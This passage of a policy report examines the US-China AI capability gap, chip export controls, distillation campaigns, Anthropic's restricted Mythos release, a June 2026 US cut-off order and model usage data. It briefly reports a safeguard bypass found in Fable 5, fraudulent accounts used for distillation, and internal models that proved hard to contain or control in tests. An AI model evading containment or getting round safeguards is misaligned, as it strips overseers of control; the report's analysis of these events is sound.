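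Using Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 estimated an ECI of about 161 for Mythos Preview and extended the trends of the Chinese developers to that level. Moonshot would reach it 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's release (90 percent interval, 7.1 to 10.6 months), and Z.ai would take 8.8 months (6.6 to 12.5). A trend through the best Chinese models from all developers gave 11 months. In June, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

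In hacking, Chinese developers seem to have caught up slightly earlier than these forecasts predicted. In September, Anthropic's testers found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials, against 6 percent for Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, noted that earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had never done this. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and the model's weights have been public since November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares it on three new simulated networks with Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview on this kind of task about six and a half months after its release.

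It is less clear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos Preview in general ability. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points and fourth place on the company's index. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 53 each. scaling01 estimated that Fable 5, the version before Fable 5.1, was within about one ECI point of Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may well have reached that level. But Kimi K3 did much better on this index than on the ECI, and the same could be true of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

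The leading models have also improved. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of the change in the gap may come from Artificial Analysis's October revision of the index. Revisions can change scores a lot. Kimi K3, for example, scored 57 in July and only 44 in October, a figure that Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, took from The Decoder.

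Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest simulated network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into that network in every completed run. AISI concludes that the gap in hacking ability between leading and following models has broadly held since July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's method and puts GLM-5.3's lag at the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months.

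### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Followers have stayed this close with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) put together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from April, considers whether developers in their position could make up the difference by using compute more efficiently. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. The essay examines three routes:

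- Followers could invent better methods of their own. DeepSeek has done so, and a shortage of compute encourages developers to take risks on unusual ideas. But testing ideas takes compute too, and some inventions save more in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Epoch suspects that the leaders innovate faster.
- They could copy the leaders' methods. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, despite limited public information. But a new training run might take three months, during which the leaders keep improving. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.
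- They could use distillation to copy some of the abilities of the leaders' models. Epoch finds this the most convincing explanation.

Epoch estimates that distillation can give a developer similar broad abilities with several times less compute, but the evidence is thin. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, the compute savings were several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, which suggests that narrow tests exaggerate the benefit. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its recipe. If distillation cut the compute needed by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to 2.5-fold.

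Distillation does not take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from exchanges with Claude. But small models learn only part of what the larger model can do. R1 answered 71.5 percent of the science questions correctly, compared with 62.1 percent for a student model with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent for one with 1.5 billion. Followers still have to run their own trial-and-error training for the hardest reasoning tasks, and leaders can choose not to release their best models.

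Epoch concludes that a developer with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully catch up, although it calls its evidence limited. It guesses that the gap in compute between the two countries has been roughly constant, and that this has kept the gap in ability roughly constant too. Kimi K3 and its successor came out after the essay and did better than it might suggest, at least on the Artificial Analysis index.

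On that index, leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. This may be partly because scores can't go above 100, which makes progress harder for whoever is ahead. scaling01 corrected for this and still found that Moonshot and Z.ai had improved faster at their peak. They may have benefited from distillation, or from seeing what worked for the leader. The index also uses well-known tests that developers can train for, and looking only at the two fastest Chinese developers means selecting the ones whose choices worked out.

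### How many developers are close

In late October 2026, at least four developers had a model within five points of the top score on the Artificial Analysis index: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States, and Moonshot in China. A looser standard would add Meta and SpaceX from the United States and several more Chinese companies.

Chinese developers are also close to each other. In August, on an earlier version of the index, models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 53 and one from Alibaba scored 52, compared with Kimi K3's 57 in July. According to Willison, the Alibaba model is small enough to run on a good laptop. Tencent published a large open-weight model the same month, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists a Xiaomi model among the strong models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook. CAISI had already remarked in November 2025 on the growing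 number of capable Chinese developers.

A leader that wanted to shut rivals out would therefore have to stay ahead of or block half a dozen Chinese companies, and if one failed, the others would remain. The American companies are rivals too, but the US government could in principle restrain them all at once.

### Signs that the gap may widen

The growth models suggest that a lead widens if AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

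METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

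Backward-looking lags are slow to reflect a change like this. Suppose leader and follower both gain 18 ECI points a year and the follower is five months, or 7.5 points, behind. The leader then doubles its pace. For the next five months the backward-looking lag stays at five months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Meanwhile the gap in ability doubles to 15 points, which the follower would need ten months to close. A year after the change, the backward-looking lag is 8.5 months and the forward-looking lag is 17.

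METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, so followers that kept to their old pace should be falling behind on backward-looking measures too. AISI's hacking tests don't show them falling behind. Followers may also have sped up, with the help of their own AI or by copying. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Estimates of how fast Anthropic is pulling away also depend heavily on Mythos Preview. Without that model, scaling01's estimate of Anthropic's progress falls from 25 ECI points a year to 18.1, not far above Z.ai's 16.2.

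Compute may matter more in the next few years than it has so far. Epoch expects American developers to have data centres with millions of chips each, while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold back their Chinese rivals. It therefore thinks the gap in ability is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029. It is much less sure about later years, when China may make better chips. More chips would also let the leaders automate more of their research. Jie Tang, who later made the prediction about Mythos, had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

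Public scores also miss models that developers have not released. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro came eight months after 24 February. American developers also test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the true lag.

In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored two points higher than both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, scaling01 had argued that Kimi K3 looked competitive only because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that nobody would talk of China catching up once those models were released. Holding models back had hidden part of the American lead for a few months, but followers improved during that time.

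METR saw internal data on some unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently believes its rivals could still use what it knows.

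## Attempts to withhold chips and models

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite American efforts to hold them back. Since 2022, governments and companies have withheld advanced chips from China, American models from Chinese users, and one American model from nearly everybody. China is now drafting restrictions of its own. Each attempt happened only once, in a field changing quickly for other reasons, so we can see what followed but usually can't tell what would have happened without it.

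### American controls on chips

Several steps in making advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light. A government with power over any of these companies can limit how many chips a rival gets.

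In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials then changed the performance thresholds, restricted more manufacturing tools, and blacklisted many more Chinese companies. They also extended the rules to some products made outside the United States, which drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will. In April 2025 Washington banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits for China. A broader Biden-era rule would have controlled where advanced chips went worldwide, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

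The policy loosened in December 2025, when the administration decided to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200.

China can't yet replace these chips with its own. Huawei, its best-known maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis of the two companies' plans cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Huawei's output could still grow in 2027, because the percentage falls whenever Nvidia's output grows faster. The comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

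Nvidia's output is thus 25 times Huawei's, but American firms have only about seven times as much compute as Chinese firms, by Colin Kahl's estimates. The first ratio compares one year's production by two companies, while the second compares all the compute each country's firms control, but Chinese firms could hardly have reached a seventh of the American total with Huawei's chips alone. Earlier purchases, legal sales of weaker chips, other Chinese chipmakers and smuggling probably account for much of the rest.

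Some of the smuggling is large-scale. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to US officials and news reports, DeepSeek trained a recent model on banned chips.

Chinese companies can also use the chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-May.

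### Whether the chip controls work

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the export controls "incredibly successful". It argues that a lead in chips also becomes a lead in algorithms, because developers with more compute can run more experiments. This effect should get stronger as AI does more of the research. Executives at leading Chinese developers have called the shortage of compute a main constraint and blamed the controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that getting restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference.

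The Cairo Review considers the controls a failure. DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite them, and Huawei began rebuilding the whole chip supply chain inside China. The article estimates that the controls cost chip and equipment companies hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they could have spent on research. It also warns that the controls make a conflict over Taiwan more likely.

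The gap between American and Chinese models can't settle this dispute. By some measures it has narrowed since 2022, but without the controls it might have closed. China was also behind before the controls began, so its lag doesn't prove that they work. Other things changed during the same years, including how much Chinese developers learned from American models. A better test would compare Chinese developers that differed only in their chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train on Nvidia chips abroad and Meituan has trained on Chinese ones, but the three companies also differ in staff, data and budget.

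Meituan, a food delivery company, released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Meituan trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive large model without Nvidia, though China may not be able to make enough chips for every developer to do the same, and training on them may cost more. Chinese AI chips may also depend on foreign parts, since China can't yet make high-bandwidth memory on a large scale.

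LongCat fits the claim that the controls push China towards self-reliance, because a company that can't buy from Nvidia has a reason to make do with local chips. Local chipmakers then get customers, revenue and engineers who know their products. Anthropic replies that China started its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls, and that there is little evidence these programmes will catch up. The cloud executive who wanted American chips also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's own efforts. If that is right, the controls reduce China's compute without adding much to its drive for independence.

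Both effects could be real, with the loss of compute coming first. Dodge and Hochberg cited estimates that Western control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Counting from October 2022, about a quarter to two-fifths of that control would be gone by now. The export controls would then help the United States most if the decisive period in AI came within the next few years, and they could backfire if it came in the late 2030s.

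Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling and China's use of offshore data centres. One study it cites estimates that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic thinks that tighter restrictions and action against distillation might together secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its favourable scenario, China matches the best American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. That would be a long delay by today's standards, but a rival that gets every ability a year or two late is not shut out unless the leader uses the time to stop it.

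The controls also affect third countries. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario, Chinese companies use American chips at home, which frees Chinese chips for export. Huawei and Alibaba then build data centres around the world that run cheap models a little behind the frontier. Anthropic considers this dangerous because it would give Beijing influence. But a buyer in Indonesia or Kenya would have a second supplier, which would make it harder for either the United States or China to shut that buyer out.

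### Keeping Chinese users off American models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. A company has to know who its customers are to enforce such a ban, which is difficult when it has millions.

According to Anthropic, Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around the ban, then collect the models' answers for distillation. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* puts one set of alleged campaigns at 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so a single account need not look suspicious. Epoch AI found that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and 16 million exchanges would supply that many if each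 averaged 250 tokens, which is less than a page of text.

These accusations come mainly from companies that lose business to the models they say were copied from their own. But Anthropic also cites Chinese sources, including an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that Chinese developers depend on.

The White House science office issued a memo on distillation in the spring of 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic has asked Congress to state clearly that distillation campaigns are illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves room for doubt. It also wants American developers to be able to share information about attacks with each other and the government. A developer that recognises a campaign can close the accounts involved, but the same people can open new ones.

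In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models might slip as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. According to AISI, the gap in hacking ability had not widened by December. It is probably too early to see an effect, because models released in the autumn could have been trained on answers that their developers collected before the crackdown. The H200 sales will also make the effect harder to measure, since extra chips would help the same companies that the crackdown is meant to slow.

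A company can stop distillation entirely by not selling access to a model, but it gives up the revenue. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, although for a reason other than preventing distillation.

### One model for fifty organisations

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from using the model to find security flaws. It gave access to members of a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme began with eleven named American partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Google was also one of the eleven, so Anthropic gave the model to one of its closest competitors while refusing it to most of the world's banks and governments.

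No company outside the United States had publicly received access in the first weeks, according to ORF Middle East. Foreign officials worried both that their institutions would be attacked and that American competitors would have better protection. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said on 21 April that "all relevant institutions" should have access to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). The European Central Bank called in risk officers from the banks it supervises. India's finance minister held an emergency meeting on 23 April and told banks to share information about threats as they arose. Switzerland's financial regulator, by contrast, warned that making such models broadly available without controls would be a systemic risk.

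Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, but the White House objected, as The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve so many customers, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that compute was "not a constraint". If the officials were right, every new customer would have taken capacity from existing ones, including US agencies such as the National Security Agency.

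British banks were among those still waiting. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, blamed the delay on the process with the US administration, according to Europinion. Britain was only partly excluded, because AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's next model before its release in June.

On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was inviting about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that they included Samsung and NATO. In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

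The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer for access. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May to ask for access on its behalf. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. The Commission said it would use its new powers under the EU's AI Act from August if necessary. Anthropic offered ENISA access around the start of June. Some of the remaining delay was because European officials still had to arrange a secure way to use the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

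In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ENISA began testing its successor, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra about a week after releasing it. IAPP reported that OpenAI had also offered the Commission an earlier model while Anthropic was under pressure to share Mythos. Competition between the two American companies gave European officials another way to get a powerful model, which a government order covering both companies would have removed.

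Organisations without access to Mythos also got some of the benefits. By early June, Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In one month, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs than in all of 2025. Anyone who uses Firefox is safer as a result, including people at banks that never had access. But those banks couldn't use Mythos to check software they had written themselves. Attackers who study a published fix can also sometimes work out how to break into systems that haven't installed it.

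Nobody can tell from this episode how much damage the restriction prevented or caused. That would require comparing the attacks banks suffered with those they would have suffered if both defenders and criminals had been able to use the model.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

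Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

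The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that several weaker models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot in China, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get from a Chinese company.

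Some organisations, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA was cut off less than two weeks after Anthropic had offered it a place (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often.

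European politicians took the episode as a warning. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe couldn't keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU pool its compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, as Fortune (2026) reported. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

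By Sacra's count, governments have committed more than $100 billion to their own AI, and the June order gives them another reason to spend it. We can't tell how much of that money they would have spent anyway. A country that builds a data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on the United States for the next generation.

The 19-day interruption was too short to show what a long one would do. Most users could manage with an older model for that long, and it wouldn't have helped or hurt any foreign developer much. But Washington showed that it could cut off a leading American model worldwide within hours, and the Commerce Department kept the power to do so again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Companies that sell to foreigners may now have to identify them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos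 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. With such checks, the government could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, which would make another order easier to issue.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic was still restricting Mythos. It opened a wider programme in October with three levels of access for security professionals. On 30 November it offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). By then, anyone with enough hardware could run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

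### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also keep models entirely to themselves, at least for a time. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some staff were discussing whether to use future frontier models only internally.

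OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe.

The companies present withholding a model as a question of safety, but it would exclude customers and rivals whatever the motive. Nobody outside the company could use the model or distil it. Its owner could still use it for research, and the growth models suggest that a lead could widen fastest in this case. America's allies would be excluded as well as China. The Cairo Review article predicted in 2025 that developers would stop releasing their most advanced systems, and that other governments, including allied ones, would find it harder to tell how close the leaders were to AGI.

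We can't judge from the November reports how large the hidden lead is. Companies always have unreleased models, because testing takes time, and Chinese developers have them too. The gap has grown only if American companies are now holding back better models than before, or holding them back for longer.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical information systems, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also prohibit exports of some designs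 for AI chips with stacked components. Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted experts who said the catalogue would not impede exchange with other countries. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This might make foreign users more dependent on China, because a Chinese company could cut off an online service in an afternoon, as Anthropic did in June, but could not cut off a model on the customer's own computers.

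Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The draft did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. Beijing could still use the licences later to decide which models Chinese companies may give away, and its decisions would affect every country that relies on free Chinese models.

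China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies have produced almost no results to examine. Only a requirement to register some transfers in advance is in force, and it took effect on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

By May 2025, China had answered the American chip controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which manufacturers in many industries need. The Cairo Review predicted that the bans would stop production at some electric car makers and force Western countries to rebuild whole supply chains. A leader in AI that tries to cut off a rival therefore has to consider which of its own supplies the rival can block.

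### What each attempt denied, and for how long

| Attempt | Whom it affected | What they lost | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Chinese developers and chipmakers | Part of their ability to build frontier models and to serve users | Since October 2022, looser for the H200 since December 2025 |
| Bans on Chinese users and action against distillation | Chinese developers, firms and individuals | Legal use of the best American models, and some chances to copy them | Still in force, with many evasions |
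| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Everyone outside about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Use of the model | Nine weeks for most of its general abilities, over six months for hacking |
| The June 2026 order | Nearly all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use of both models | 19 days for Fable 5, longer for some Mythos partners |
| Models kept internal | Everyone outside the company | Use of the models | Up to six weeks for Mythos Preview, unknown for current ones |
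| China's draft controls | Foreign firms and governments | Some Chinese technology, and restricted models on their own servers | Not yet in force |

Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, which was about as capable in general but refused to help with hacking. The wait for a model with similar hacking ability lasted until late October, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. A bank that could not or would not use a Chinese model would have waited longer.

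Only the chip controls clearly reduced a rival's ability to build frontier models, and several Chinese developers still had enough chips to stay close to the frontier. The restrictions on models affected use much more than development, although they also made distillation harder.

The effects on military power are the hardest to see. American agencies had Mythos Preview from the spring, and China had no comparable model of its own until the autumn, so the United States may have had an advantage for about half a year in finding flaws in other countries' computer systems. It is not publicly known whether it used that advantage. Such a brief advantage in one kind of operation would not have removed China's nuclear deterrent or most of its other forces.

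None of the attempts shows how the economic gains from AI would be divided if rivals were shut out for a long time. Chinese companies may have lost foreign customers because they had too few chips to serve them, but the American bans also left them the whole Chinese market. The cut-offs that excluded nearly everyone ended within weeks or months, too soon for a firm or a country to fall far behind its competitors. The chip controls have lasted four years but have never been complete.

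## Usage data: which countries' models people and firms choose

Most people and companies outside China can still choose between American and Chinese AI. Some of their choices are visible on OpenRouter, an online marketplace where programmers can use models from dozens of developers through a single account. Chinese models now handle most of the text there, but customers spend more on American ones.

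### Tokens and money on OpenRouter

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most popular models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. The nine models covered 62 percent of the traffic, so these totals don't give either country's full share. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 handled 65 trillion tokens, nearly a third of the site's total.

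The change came as open-weight models grew from 31 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers are Chinese, and those seven supply 83 percent of open-weight tokens, according to *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. If that share held in late November, their models handled about 65 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter.

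Closed models, most of them American, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending but only 22 percent of tokens, so they must have cost about ten times as much per token as open-weight models.

Token counts also exaggerate how much separate work a model does. AI agents carry out a task in many steps and resend earlier instructions and files to the model at each one. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user. Agents accounted for 79 percent of tokens in November but only 21 percent of requests. People who run agents pay for much of the same text repeatedly, so they have a strong reason to pick a cheap model.

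American models keep more of their customers on harder work. Software implementation is the largest category of spending on the site. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22 percent of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro was second at 10.1 percent, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, on a Chinese state portal.

OpenRouter misses most paying users of closed models. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT usually buys from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider. The data also leaves out people who subscribe to a chatbot app and companies that run Chinese models on their own servers. Spending on the site is also small. Customers paid an average of 14 cents per million tokens in late November, so the 250 trillion tokens of the month's last full week were worth at most about $35 million.

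### Downloads, research papers and chatbots

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Developers also based 70 percent of new adaptations in February 2026 on Chinese models.

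Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, gives a lower Chinese share of downloads, 41 percent. That figure covers all of Hugging Face, including many models that don't generate text.

Download counts are weak evidence about frontier models. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (another word for weights), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may serve millions of customers with it. Lambert and Brand also compared each release's downloads with those of models of similar size. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the benchmark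 for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell short of it.

Research papers give a better idea of where the users are. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and trained software to separate papers that used a language model from papers that only mentioned one. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 81 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in the first half of 2026, when Qwen reached 22 percent. Dunivin estimates that researchers used Chinese open-weight models in 37 percent of papers with at least one Chinese institution, but in only 9 percent of papers with no visible link to China. Much of the demand for Chinese models may therefore come from China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs. The figures also lag slightly behind current use, because researchers publish months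 after they pick a model.

Most people use AI through chatbot apps, and American companies lead that market almost everywhere outside China. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. DeepSeek does best where American companies offer no service. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share in 2025 at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It put the share at 11 to 14 percent in several African countries, where DeepSeek's free chatbot appeals to people who can't afford a subscription.

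Surveys of large companies have found far less use of Chinese models than OpenRouter's data suggests. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in late 2025 and estimated that open-weight models handled 11 percent of large companies' AI use and Chinese ones about 1 percent. Menlo has a financial interest in the result because it invests in Anthropic, and open-weight models have improved a lot since the survey. By June 2026 they handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web developers, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

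Start-ups seem keener on Chinese models. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz guessed that an American start-up that pitches with open-weight models has an 80 percent chance of using Chinese ones, the newsletter Memorandum reported. His figure leaves out start-ups that use only closed models, though people sometimes repeat it as a figure for all start-ups.

### American companies that run Chinese models

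A company that runs a downloaded model doesn't have to tell anyone, not even the developer. In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began asking companies about it, and their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)). They examined three companies, whose answers Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises:

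- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One assistant deals with about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
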